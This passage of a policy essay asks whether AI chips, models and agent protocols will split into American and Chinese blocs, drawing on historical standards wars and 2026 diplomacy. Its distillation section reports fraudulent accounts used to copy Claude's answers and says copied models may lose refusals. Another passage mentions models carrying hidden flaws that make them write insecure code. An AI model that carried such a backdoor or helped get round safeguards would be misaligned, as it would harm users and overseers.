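- Moderate fragmentation costs 0.42% to 1.02%. The higher figure applies if AI mostly replaces workers, the lower one if it mostly helps them.
- Extreme fragmentation costs about five times as much.
- Countries that lag in AI lose four to nine times as much as the leaders. In one moderate scenario the leading country even gains slightly.
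- Countries that keep good relations with both sides gain 0.35% to 0.72% under moderate fragmentation, because investment passes through them. The gain disappears in the extreme case.

The model's "moderate" level of barriers is roughly where the world has been since 2022, and the loss at that level is measured against a world with no such barriers. If the model is right, most of that loss has therefore already happened, and a future split would add the difference between the moderate and extreme losses.

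The exact numbers deserve little weight. One parameter in the model sets how strongly political distance discourages investment. The investment costs stated for moderate fragmentation imply that it is about 1, but those stated for extreme fragmentation imply about 4. The model also sets the share of production that depends on AI capital at 15%, which the paper describes as an upper bound.

More importantly for an AI split, the model contains no network effects. It leaves out the work of rewriting CUDA code or finding an agent that uses the right protocol, and only about 38% of the loss it estimates comes from AI. Including interoperability problems would raise the estimate. The model also doesn't let countries respond by building a cheaper rival stack, and including that response could lower the estimate.

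### What competition gives back

A second supplier can leave customers better off even if it splits the network. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for an AI service worth $150 to it, and $50 of that value depends on the network. If a split costs 15% of the network's value, the company loses $7.50 a month, and a $10 price cut would more than cover that. If the split costs 48%, the company loses $24, and the same price cut would cover less than half of it.

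The price cut is mostly a transfer from the supplier to its customers. The world as a whole gains only if more people can afford the service or competition leads to better products. But a country that imports all its AI has good reason to count the whole cut as a benefit, because foreign suppliers bear the loss.

There is already some evidence of such pressure on prices, since DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than an American model in most of the US government's comparisons. But this competition arose while customers could still switch between the two through similar APIs and run the Chinese model on American chips, so rivals don't have to be incompatible to compete. In the two-company example at the start of this section, customers have two suppliers whether or not the products work together, and they are better off when the products do.

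Incompatibility can strengthen competition for a while, because each side competes hard for early users. Farrell and Klemperer think it more often weakens competition in the long run, since suppliers stop trying to win each other's locked-in customers. Katz and Shapiro mention one argument for incompatibility, which is that a company may not invest enough to build a network if it has to share it with everyone. That argument seems weaker for a state-backed system, because its sponsor has reasons other than profit to fund it.

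Duplication takes engineers away from other work, as it did for those who remade DeepSeek's Nvidia libraries for Ascend. But separate teams facing different limits sometimes find different solutions. DeepSeek, which had to use its chips sparingly, developed a method of sending data between chips while they calculate, and developers elsewhere can use it because DeepSeek published it. If each bloc kept such methods secret, the world would fund two research efforts, and each bloc could use the results of only one.

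A separate system also insures a country against losing access to a shared network. If a split permanently reduced the value a country gets from AI by 5%, it would be as bad on average as a 5% risk each year of losing access for the whole year. If the split reduced that value by 48%, the yearly risk would have to be close to one in two for the losses to be equal. In 2026, foreigners lost access to two Anthropic models for nineteen days. That was a much smaller loss than a year without any AI, and a second supplier would have covered most of it. For most countries, keeping a spare open-weight model and enough chips to run it should be far cheaper insurance than leaving the shared network.

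## What happened when governments backed rival standards before?

Governments have paid for several rival standards. France backed its own colour television system in the 1960s, the Soviet bloc copied IBM's computers, China developed its own 3G mobile standard, and four powers built separate satellite navigation systems. Of these, only the navigation systems still run side by side, and hardly any phone users notice that there is more than one.

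### SECAM, the French colour television system

American broadcasters adopted a colour television system called NTSC in 1953. It had trouble keeping colours steady, so engineers in France and West Germany developed alternatives. The French inventor Henri de France patented SECAM in 1956, and the German company Telefunken presented PAL in 1962.

A colour broadcast consists of a black-and-white picture plus two colour signals. PAL sends both colour signals at once, while SECAM alternates between them line by line, and the television stores each signal until the other arrives. NTSC's competitors said that only 5% of the parts differed between the three systems, according to *Europe*, a Time article from the period. But a set made only for PAL showed SECAM programmes in black and white, and vice versa.

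France backed its own television standard partly to protect its television makers. *The CCIR, the standards and the TV sets' market in France (1948-1985)*, a history of the dispute, cites a government adviser's estimate that German sets cost 25% to 30% less to produce. The Common Market left France few other ways to keep German sets out. France was also concerned about prestige. The French computer maker Bull had needed a deal with the American company General Electric in 1964, and the government wanted an electronics industry that could stand on its own.

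The same adviser, Philippe Olivier, described the diplomatic plan in 1965. France would win over the Soviet Union, and the other socialist countries would follow. East Germany's choice would then bring in West Germany, and support for PAL would collapse. The plan worked up to East Germany, but West Germany did not follow.

France signed its agreement with Moscow on 22 March 1965 and told West Germany only three days beforehand, according to Pfeil's *Der Platz der wissenschaftlich-technologischen Beziehungen im Prozeß der Europäischen Integration*. At a conference in Vienna two weeks later, 22 delegations voted for SECAM, 12 for PAL and 6 for NTSC. But the international committee that held the vote could only make recommendations, and most of Western Europe, where the profitable markets were, chose PAL. In 1969 an Italian official told the West German embassy that France had offered the head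 of Fiat a larger stake in Citroën if he supported SECAM, but Italy still chose PAL.

The results for French industry were mixed. SECAM's patents earned about 500 million francs, compared with 100 million francs spent on research, partly because PAL used some of them. French companies still dominated their home market in 1984, when Japanese companies had taken over much of the market in the rest of Europe. But France accounted for only 2.1% of the television exports of nine Western European countries in 1982. The Soviet bloc built its own sets and, according to the history, paid no licence fees, though that can't be entirely true of East Germany, since Pfeil records a licence contract from May 1969.

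Viewers paid for much of this incompatibility, but they also found ways round it. When Switzerland chose PAL in 1967, French-speaking Swiss needed multi-standard sets to watch French programmes in colour, according to the Swiss National Museum's *When colour television came to Switzerland* (2018). East Germans bought PAL decoders to watch West German television. From 1975, cheaper integrated circuits let Philips's French subsidiary make sets that received both systems. Broadcasters often edited in PAL and converted the result to SECAM for transmission, according to RedShark News' *France had a national HD TV system in 1949*. Many Eastern European countries switched to PAL after communism fell, and digital television has since replaced both systems in most places.

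### The Soviet bloc's copies of IBM computers

In the early 1960s Soviet factories built many kinds of computer that couldn't run each other's programs. Users also modified their machines, so even two computers of the same model could be incompatible. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of large and small computers that all ran the same software, and Soviet planners decided to copy it.

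In December 1969, the Soviet Union, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland signed the official agreement on a computer series called ES EVM, for "Unified System of Electronic Computing Machines". Western analysts knew the series as Ryad. A senior Soviet scientist had leaked the decision about five years before the signing, according to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*.

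The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) gives the main motives for copying IBM's design. Copying would save development time and make Eastern Europe less dependent on Western suppliers. IBM's design also came with an enormous stock of software, much of it openly available. The Soviet bloc funded a rival supply of computers but tried to keep the American standard, much as Huawei now tries to make its chips familiar to CUDA programmers.

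The copies varied in quality. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers* (1980) reports that East Germany's ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran its programs without trouble. Hungarian engineers tried to run an IBM program on a Soviet ES-1020 and failed. There were several reasons for such failures:

- IBM's microprograms, the lowest-level instructions inside the machine, depended on the timing of IBM's own circuits, so the Soviets had to write new ones.
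- The Soviet operating system was not an exact duplicate of IBM's.
- The machines typically had only about a quarter of the planned memory, and many IBM programs needed more disk storage than they offered.

Western experts thought the bloc took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The commands stayed in English, and some operators had to work with a dictionary beside them.

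East Germany alone spent at least 7,000 person-years of scientific and engineering work to reach working Ryad prototypes. A Soviet planning official had hinted at 12,000 to 15,000 computers between 1971 and 1975, but the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc produced about 1,700. It was less sure of its figures for 1975, the year with the highest output. Factories were short of integrated circuits, and the armed forces took the best ones first. Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland joined reluctantly. Poland preferred its own ODRA computers, which it built under a British licence, but came under growing Soviet pressure to make Ryads instead.

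Copying also kept the bloc behind IBM, because its engineers could not copy a machine until IBM had designed it. The CIA estimated that the bloc was about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and expected the gap to widen. It predicted that by the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones from the early 1970s. IBM was also moving parts of its operating system into proprietary microcode, which outsiders found much harder to copy.

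The project did give the bloc its first common family of computers. Western export controls kept the bloc from importing computers on a large scale, and its own factories eventually made more than 15,000 of the new machines. But after 1989 customers could buy Western computers, and the industry lost its captive market. Bulgaria's large computer industry almost disappeared.

### China's 3G standard

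China's 3G project grew out of a contest between second-generation (2G) mobile standards, which the government-backed GSM had won. The telecommunications administrations of 26 European countries decided in 1982 to create GSM as a common standard, and by 2002 it had 75% of the world's 2G subscribers. Japan's government also backed a national 2G standard, PDC, but no foreign operator adopted it.

According to *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars* (Marukawa, 2014), Japanese companies had not helped create the GSM mobile phone standard, and they had to pay licence fees of 6% to 10% of a handset's price to sell GSM phones. Chinese companies paid nothing as long as they didn't export, under a tacit agreement with the patent holders. China first tried to build up its handset makers by protecting them from foreign competition. Their share of the home market rose from zero in 1998 to 55%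 in 2003, then fell back below half. The ministry in charge concluded that China needed to control the underlying technology.

The result was TD-SCDMA, which combined work by a government institute, the German company Siemens and Chinese-American engineers. The ministry supported it in four main ways:

- It set up a fund of 700 million yuan for companies that developed the standard.
- It gave TD-SCDMA 155 MHz of radio spectrum, compared with 180 MHz for its two foreign rivals, W-CDMA and CDMA2000, combined.
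- It let no operator launch 3G until TD-SCDMA was ready. China therefore got 3G in 2009, eight years after W-CDMA's first commercial launch.
- It made China Mobile, the largest operator, use TD-SCDMA, although the company wanted W-CDMA.

China Mobile's customers could still call people on other networks, because operators connected their exchanges. The incompatibility was between phones and the radio network, so customers mainly suffered from a poor choice of handsets. Fierce Network's *How far will China go to make TD-SCDMA a success?* reports that China Mobile's head admitted TD-SCDMA was "a few years behind" its rivals. At the end of 2012, the company had 71% of China's 2G subscribers but only 38% of its 3G subscribers.

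By 2014 China Mobile had invested an estimated 200 billion yuan in the TD-SCDMA standard, according to Caixin's *China Mobile's Dead End on the 3G Highway* (2014). Much of that would have gone into a 3G network anyway, so only part of it was due to the choice of TD-SCDMA. The years of delay may have been the greater loss, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

The rivalry faded with 4G. The W-CDMA and CDMA2000 camps both backed a new standard called LTE, and China's successor technology, TD-LTE, became one of its two versions. Most networks use one frequency for sending and another for receiving, while TD-LTE alternates between sending and receiving on a single frequency. Phone chips could handle both versions. China Mobile sold handsets that worked on five kinds of network, and the Japanese operator SoftBank ran both versions.

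Marukawa argues that standards wars are fiercest when the expected market is large and switching is expensive. Better chips had already made switching between 3G networks cheap, but governments still fought hard over 3G because they remembered how much Japan had lost in 2G. He accepts that China became a creator of standards, but thinks that being one was worth much less by then. Apple overtook Nokia, long central to mobile technology, without helping to create the 2G, 3G or 4G standards. It is plausible that China's standards project gave its engineers experience that helped them with later standards, though Huawei was also learning by selling GSM and W-CDMA equipment abroad.

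### Four satellite navigation systems

The United States built GPS for its armed forces, and the Soviet Union built GLONASS for similar reasons. Other governments didn't want to depend on a signal that the United States could degrade or cut off. The European Union developed Galileo under civilian control, and the initial satellites cost about €10 billion. China joined Galileo in 2003 but also built its own system, BeiDou, which reached global coverage in 2020.

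The systems differ in their signals and clocks. GPS satellites share a frequency and use different codes so that receivers can tell them apart. GLONASS satellites originally shared a code and used different frequencies, so a receiver for both systems needed more complicated radio parts.

Combining the systems is worth the trouble because a receiver can then find its position even when no single system has enough satellites in view. The receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive. It needs four satellites because it has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A second system adds a fifth unknown, the difference between the two systems' clocks. If tall buildings leave a phone with a view of three GPS satellites and two Galileo satellites, neither system is enough alone, but together they provide the five measurements needed. A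 user therefore gains from every extra system, even if its sponsor built it to avoid relying on the others.

Europe and the United States still had to keep their signals from conflicting. Galileo's planned encrypted signal for governments would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so American forces couldn't have jammed Galileo's signal without harming their own. In June 2004 the two sides agreed that the EU would change its encrypted signal and that both would use a common basis for their main civilian signals.

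Engineers later refined that common design. Galileo adds two waveforms together and the new GPS signal switches between them, but both spread their power across the radio frequencies in the same way, so manufacturers can use much of the same radio hardware for both. The agreement came eighteen months before the first Galileo satellite launched, so Europe could make its changes at the design stage.

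Governments have also pushed manufacturers to support their systems. Russia threatened import duties on devices that lacked GLONASS, and new smartphones sold in the EU must be able to use Galileo to locate emergency callers. These rules did little harm, in large part because they made companies add a system without making them remove GPS.

### What made the splits better or worse

| | SECAM | ES EVM | TD-SCDMA | Satellite navigation |
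|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap converters? | Yes, at least by the mid-1970s | No, many programs needed rewriting | Yes for calls, through links between networks | Not needed, because receivers use the signals directly |
| Could users use several systems at once? | Yes, with dual-standard sets | Rarely | Yes, with multi-mode phones | Yes, usually on one chip |
| Did the sponsor control a large home market? | Yes | Yes, in the Soviet Union and to some extent in its allies | Partly, because rivals also got licences in 2009 | Only partly, since foreign signals reach everyone |
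| Did the next generation help? | Yes, digital television replaced both systems | No, the bloc copied IBM again | Yes, 4G included China's version | Yes, the EU and US matched their new civilian signals |

Controlled home markets kept SECAM, ES EVM and TD-SCDMA in use, but few customers who were free to choose adopted them. GSM did much better abroad, probably because 26 countries had committed to it early and several large manufacturers helped to develop it. A state-backed AI stack with many partners from the start would threaten its rivals more than a stack backed by only one country would.

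Chips that handled several systems seem to have done more than diplomacy to repair splits. SECAM and PAL never merged, and neither did the navigation systems, but people stopped noticing the difference once one device could handle the rival systems. Cheap converters can also preserve a split by making it tolerable. Marukawa points out that the world still has fourteen types of electrical plug, partly because adapters cost so little that nobody pushes for a single standard.

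Four cases can't establish a general rule, and a different four might show a different pattern. These cases are more useful for identifying which features of AI to look at.

**AI chips** most resemble the ES EVM computers. China controls a huge home market, Huawei struggles to make enough advanced chips, and software tuned for Nvidia has to be adapted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Using several systems is also expensive. Adding another radio mode to a phone costs very little, but a data centre that wants both Nvidia and Huawei has to buy two sets of chips.

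Huawei has an advantage over the Soviet factories because it doesn't have to reproduce CUDA exactly. PyTorch runs on top of both Nvidia's and Huawei's software, so it makes programs easier to move between their chips, much as FORTRAN and COBOL did between computers in the 1970s. Data centres also replace their chips every few years, which creates regular chances to converge. But Nvidia and Huawei have no shared project like 4G, and American export controls make one unlikely.

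**Models** come closest to the good outcome seen in satellite navigation. A company can use American and Chinese models through similar interfaces, and a new generation arrives every few months. China controls which models its public can use, so a legal split could persist there, but users elsewhere have little technical reason to choose one side.

**Agent protocols** are harder to match to these earlier cases. One agent can support several message formats, much as one 4G phone can support several network standards. But mandatory Chinese identity codes could mean that foreign agents need a Chinese body's approval, whereas a phone can receive Galileo's satellite signals without Europe's permission.

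The 2004 agreement is therefore most relevant to agents. China's agent codes are still new and voluntary, so governments could change the design fairly easily. They would need to agree only on the few points where their systems meet, without merging them. Once millions of agents and a body of law depend on separate registries, such an agreement will be much harder to carry out.

### Why safety makes AI different

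All four disputes were about money, prestige or independence. Nobody argued that SECAM was more dangerous than PAL, for example, and none of the sponsors tried to attract users by removing safety constraints. The Clipper chip and export-grade encryption raised issues closer to safety, but neither involved a rival national system.

The four cases are a limited guide to AI because an AI system can harm people who don't use it. When a French viewer bought an incompatible television, the loss fell mostly on that viewer. If a company runs a model that helps attackers break into networks, the victims may be in countries that never adopted the model. A converter would plainly have been good for television, but one for AI could also connect a poorly protected agent to everyone else's systems. Other governments might then have a sound reason to block the connection, which they never had with SECAM.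 A split over safety could last longer than these earlier splits did, even if converters were cheap.

The closest thing to a constraint in the four cases was the American policy of degrading the civilian GPS signal so that enemies could not use it at full precision. The United States ended that policy in May 2000, but the European Union still went ahead with Galileo because the United States could have reinstated it.

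## Are countries and developers choosing one side?

The United States and China now each lead a diplomatic group for AI. Dozens of governments have joined one or the other, but membership is so far a poor guide to whose technology a country uses. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Saudi Arabia buys American chips while a Saudi AI company offers a platform built on a Chinese model. Developers mix American and Chinese technology even more freely, because they can download many of the best Chinese models for free.

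### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a group of governments that want to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. In June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed India, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan among the members.

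The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They "encourage", "seek" and "intend", but accept no deadlines, payments or penalties. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technology. The declaration doesn't mention China, though American officials often make these complaints about Chinese industry.

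Smaller members are probably attracted mainly by the signatories' promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, though this wording leaves the United States free to refuse.

In June 2026, 35 governments also signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually known as the AI Opportunity Statement. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, more private investment and joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They also plan to explore exporting "our AI stack" together. The statement covers both open and closed models if they are "trusted", but it doesn't define that word.

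Nothing in either text stops a signatory from joining another organisation or using Chinese models.

On 15 November, the seven original signatories and three other members, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The new declaration proposes five working groups, on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security, but leaves open how members will carry out its commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

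The funding is also uncertain. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to check sensitive cargo, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing showed total funding of $0.

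*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's official Science and Technology Daily, called the declaration's ten signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain. The chip controls do restrict supply, but they come from American law, and signing the declaration doesn't exempt a country from them. One day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department extended its licence requirement for advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries.

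### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's group is meant to be a permanent institution. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai that will promote international cooperation on AI and its "healthy, orderly development".

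WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, a communications body for post-Soviet states. Six of those states joined WAICO. If WAICO does this work well, it could make a technical split less likely. But it could also spread Chinese standards, such as the new series for AI agents, to countries that have no standards of their own.

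Of the first 29 countries to sign the agreement establishing WAICO, 12 were Asian and 10 were African, and the others included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more signed at the end of July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November WAICO had 38 founding members.

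China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November. A foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China was the first country to ratify it, and that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation with Global South countries. Signing a treaty that needs ratification usually doesn't bind a country to carry it out, so most of the 38 signatories have so far taken on few legal duties. Neither the ministry's account of the agreement nor the RCC's mentions any duty to buy Chinese technology.

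| | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Statement | WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signed | December 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Signatories | 7 at first, about 25 by August 2026 | 35 | 29 at first, 38 by November 2026 |
| Main subjects | Supply chains and investment security | Light regulation, private investment, joint exports | International cooperation, governance and standards |
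| Legal form | Statement of intent | Statement of intent | Treaty that needs ratification |

The difference in form reflects what each side wants. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" that try to govern AI, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). A loose coalition lets Washington choose its partners for each project. A treaty organisation gives China a forum to host and small countries a seat they would not get in a meeting of chipmaking powers.

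Even if every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica, more than half of the world's countries have joined neither group.

### The letter asking countries to choose

In August the State Department drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026), the letter warned that any country that also joined China's framework would lose its place in the American coalition. *United States Urges Countries to Choose Sides in Global AI Race* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Kazakhstan's membership of both groups had worried American officials, which was apparently one reason for the letter.

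Accounts differ on whether anyone received the letter. El-Taher (2026), citing Reuters, reported on the Egyptian news site Al Manassa on 16 August that the department had not yet sent it. A Reuters story published the next day in Deccan Chronicle, *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026), still described the government as "preparing" to tell its partners. The claim that Singapore received a letter in August comes from an AI-generated summary, published by Caixin Global, of a column by the economist Alicia García-Herrero. The summary gives no source for the claim and may have misreported a draft as a delivered letter.

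The evidence shows that a draft was written, but not that it was delivered. This matters less because the State Department has since taken much the same position in public. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026) reports that in October the department told the Associated Press that countries can't be trusted partners while "substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence".

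The word "substantively" would let Washington treat attendance at a WAICO meeting as harmless but adoption of a Chinese identity system for agents as disloyal. However, it gives other governments little guidance on what they may safely do.

The demand also adds a condition that isn't in the signed texts. According to Caixin Global, the Trump administration had assured Singapore in May that joining Pax Silica did not require it to choose between the two powers. American officials can reply that a coalition meant to reduce dependence on China makes little sense if its members help China build an alternative. But they could have written that condition into the declaration, and some countries might then not have signed.

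### How five governments have responded

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in joining both sides. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and to Shanghai three weeks later to sign the WAICO agreement. It has the minerals and cheap electricity that both the United States and China want. This year its government signed a data centre deal involving Nvidia that could be worth $10 billion. Local officials say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

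"We don't want this binary choice," Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Chan and Tang. In late October they still described Kazakhstan as a member of both groups, so Washington had apparently not carried out its threat in the clearest case available. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did the European Union or most other members, so that is weak evidence that it was punished.

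**Singapore** helped to found Pax Silica but says it is also considering WAICO. It signed the San Francisco Declaration three weeks after Chan and Tang reported this, so it doesn't seem to have lost its place merely by considering WAICO. Its developers also use both sides' technology. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, released a version of its Sea-Lion language model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

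García-Herrero argues that Singapore can't choose, because banning Chinese models would hollow out its economy. That seems too strong. Models are among the easiest parts of the AI stack to replace, and most Singaporean companies could probably move to American or European ones within months. They would pay more and lose some work, which is a good reason to avoid a ban but wouldn't make one impossible.

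**Indonesia** has joined WAICO but also wants access to American technology. Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council, said "We should be able to be part of both" and that Indonesia should "choose the best system". Its nickel and copper give it something to bargain with. But Indonesia is one of the five countries that now need American licences for advanced chips, so Washington can put direct pressure on its data centres.

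Saudi Arabia's example suggests that the diplomatic groups matter little when a country chooses AI technology. In September the Saudi company Humain unveiled a platform built on a Chinese developer's open model. The kingdom also has a deal with Nvidia to expand its computing power. Neither arrangement required Saudi Arabia to join a group, and the two are technically compatible.

**The European Union** has aligned itself with Washington on paper. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says the signature, on 25 June, will contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Shortly before signing, the Commission adopted measures to make Europe less dependent on others. García-Herrero sees a contradiction between the two, and says Europe is giving up its strongest leverage for almost nothing in return. That leverage comes from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the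 advanced lithography machines that print the circuits on leading chips and which no American or Chinese company can replace.

Europe has probably given up less than she suggests, because a statement of intent doesn't oblige it to do anything with ASML's machines. Her argument is more convincing about the next step. If Washington demands that members turn the declaration into common export rules, Europe will find it harder to refuse than it would have before signing.

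Close American allies also hedge, but more cautiously. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told Chan and Tang that Japan would not reject cheap Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, believe aligning with the United States may be vital for Britain and Germany, which have no frontier models of their own and want access to American chips and data centres.

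Hedging works while both powers compete for the same countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says China has to court them because it is building a coalition from scratch, while the United States already has a network of allies. He says this gives "swing countries" power. China also uses development finance to win countries over. The biggest recipients of its AI-related grants and loans include Nigeria, Zambia, Ghana and Bangladesh, where free models and subsidised infrastructure are worth more than in Germany.

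Governments' purchases would be better evidence of a split than further signatures. If countries were dividing into blocs, governments would cancel contracts with one side or forbid their banks and ministries to use its products. The countries above have mostly done the opposite so far.

### What developers download and use

Developers choose models one project at a time, and the available counts measure only parts of what they do.

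*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) analysed downloads from Hugging Face, the largest public library of models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads of new models and American companies for just under 16%, the first time China had been ahead. The remaining two-thirds went to models from other countries, or from individuals and groups that often modify someone else's model.

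Downloads are a poor measure of use, for several reasons:

- A company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it. Another may download the same file every time it starts a server, and so count hundreds of times.
- Small models attract far more downloads than large ones, because people can run them on a laptop. Alibaba's Qwen family includes many small models.
- Hugging Face doesn't count copies from other libraries, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which many developers in China use.
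- Nobody downloads GPT-6 or Claude, so the figures leave out the closed models that most paying customers use.

The company OpenRouter passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In late 2025, it and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published *State of AI*, a study of about 100 trillion tokens of this traffic. Chinese open-weight models handled as little as 1.2% of the traffic in some weeks of late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, averaging about 13% over the year. Open-weight models from elsewhere averaged about 14%, and closed models handled the rest.

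This comes closer to actual use, but the sample is unusual. People choose OpenRouter because they want to compare models and switch between them, so it attracts customers who care about price and have no loyalty to one supplier. The data doesn't include use by a large bank with an OpenAI contract or a hospital that runs DeepSeek on its own machines.

Both sets of figures are about a year old and predate DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the Chinese share may well have grown. They are still good evidence that Chinese models have many users outside China, but not that those users have stopped using American ones.

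Airbnb is a typical example of an American company that uses Chinese and American models for the same job. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI and Google, and that the company relied heavily on the Chinese model Qwen because it was good, fast and cheap. Counting Airbnb as a "Chinese model user" would wrongly suggest that it had chosen a side.

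### Why nobody can recall released weights

A published model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy. DeepSeek V4-Pro takes up roughly 800 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive, and it runs without contacting DeepSeek. If DeepSeek deleted the file from every public repository, by choice or on Beijing's orders, people who already had copies could keep running the model and give copies to others.

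Developers usually can't use the licence to revoke access to a model they have released openly. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and has no clause for withdrawing that permission later.

Governments can still restrict people who use the weights. A ministry can forbid its staff to run a model, and a regulator can check which models a bank uses. Governments can also put pressure on a few large companies that distribute models. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, and Amazon and Microsoft offer Chinese models to their cloud customers. If an American law made these companies stop distributing Chinese models, most businesses would probably stop using them, even though a determined programmer could still find the files in an hour.

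A company also needs a server with several advanced chips to run a model as large as V4-Pro at a useful speed. A country that controls the supply of chips therefore has some influence over which released models people can use. Washington could in principle license chips on the condition that the buyer doesn't run Chinese models. Humain would then have to change the model on its platform or find other chips.

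Finally, old weights become less useful. A model that was close to the frontier in April may be a poor choice for difficult work a year later. China could stop further releases. Nobody can take away the weights developers have already released, but they would matter much less after two or three generations.

### The dispute over distillation

American companies object that some Chinese models gained part of their ability through distillation from American ones. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate its answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models because it is a cheap way to make a small, fast version of a large one. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

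Anthropic, which made the most detailed accusation, said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. This broke Anthropic's terms of service, and the company doesn't sell Claude in China. US officials have also accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation. Chan and Tang report that Beijing rejects the claims and says the United States is pursuing a monopoly.

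It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.05% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4. The comparison is loose, since the exchanges were split among three companies and a model learns far more from a good worked example than from an average web page. But it suggests that distillation can improve a strong model in particular skills, such as programming, without replacing the basic work of training it. DeepSeek's engineering for V4, which people can read and test, also didn't come from querying Claude.

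The ethics are less clear than either side admits. American developers trained their own models on huge amounts of text without the authors' agreement, which makes their complaint about unauthorised learning a little awkward. Their complaints about false accounts and safeguards are better founded. A model that learns a stronger model's skills from its answers doesn't necessarily learn to refuse the same requests.

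The response to distillation may affect whether blocs form more than distillation itself does. An American company that fears copying has reason to check customers' identities, limit access in some countries and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Each step makes copying harder but also makes the model less convenient for honest foreign customers, who may then prefer one they can download.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

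Most restrictions so far apply to DeepSeek's app and website, which send users' data to servers in China. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan, Australia and several American states banned the company's products from government systems shortly afterwards. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data.

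Someone who runs DeepSeek's model on a server in Milan sends nothing to China, so the privacy argument against DeepSeek's app doesn't apply. Microsoft drew this distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use the app, while the company offered the R1 model to its cloud customers.

A case for restricting the weights would need reasons other than the worry about data, such as weak safeguards, political censorship or a hidden flaw that makes the model write insecure code under certain conditions. These worries are harder to settle, because nobody can reliably rule out hidden behaviour by reading a model's weights. But they apply to some extent to every downloaded model, and testing each one would address them better than judging it by its country of origin.

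China's restrictions go further in practice. Public AI services have to register there, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in the country. A Chinese company therefore has far less choice among frontier models than a Brazilian one, so the legal split in models that many people fear has already happened for users in China.

### Can hardware split while models stay shared?

García-Herrero's column makes the best-known case for a partial split. According to Caixin Global, the argument runs roughly as follows:

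1. Whether a layer can split depends on whether a single actor can control it.
2. A few companies make advanced chips, the machines that print them and the fast memory they need. Governments can count these goods and stop them at a border.
3. Nobody can recall open weights, and distillation lets abilities leak out of closed models.
4. The likely result is therefore a real break in hardware underneath a layer of software that both sides share.

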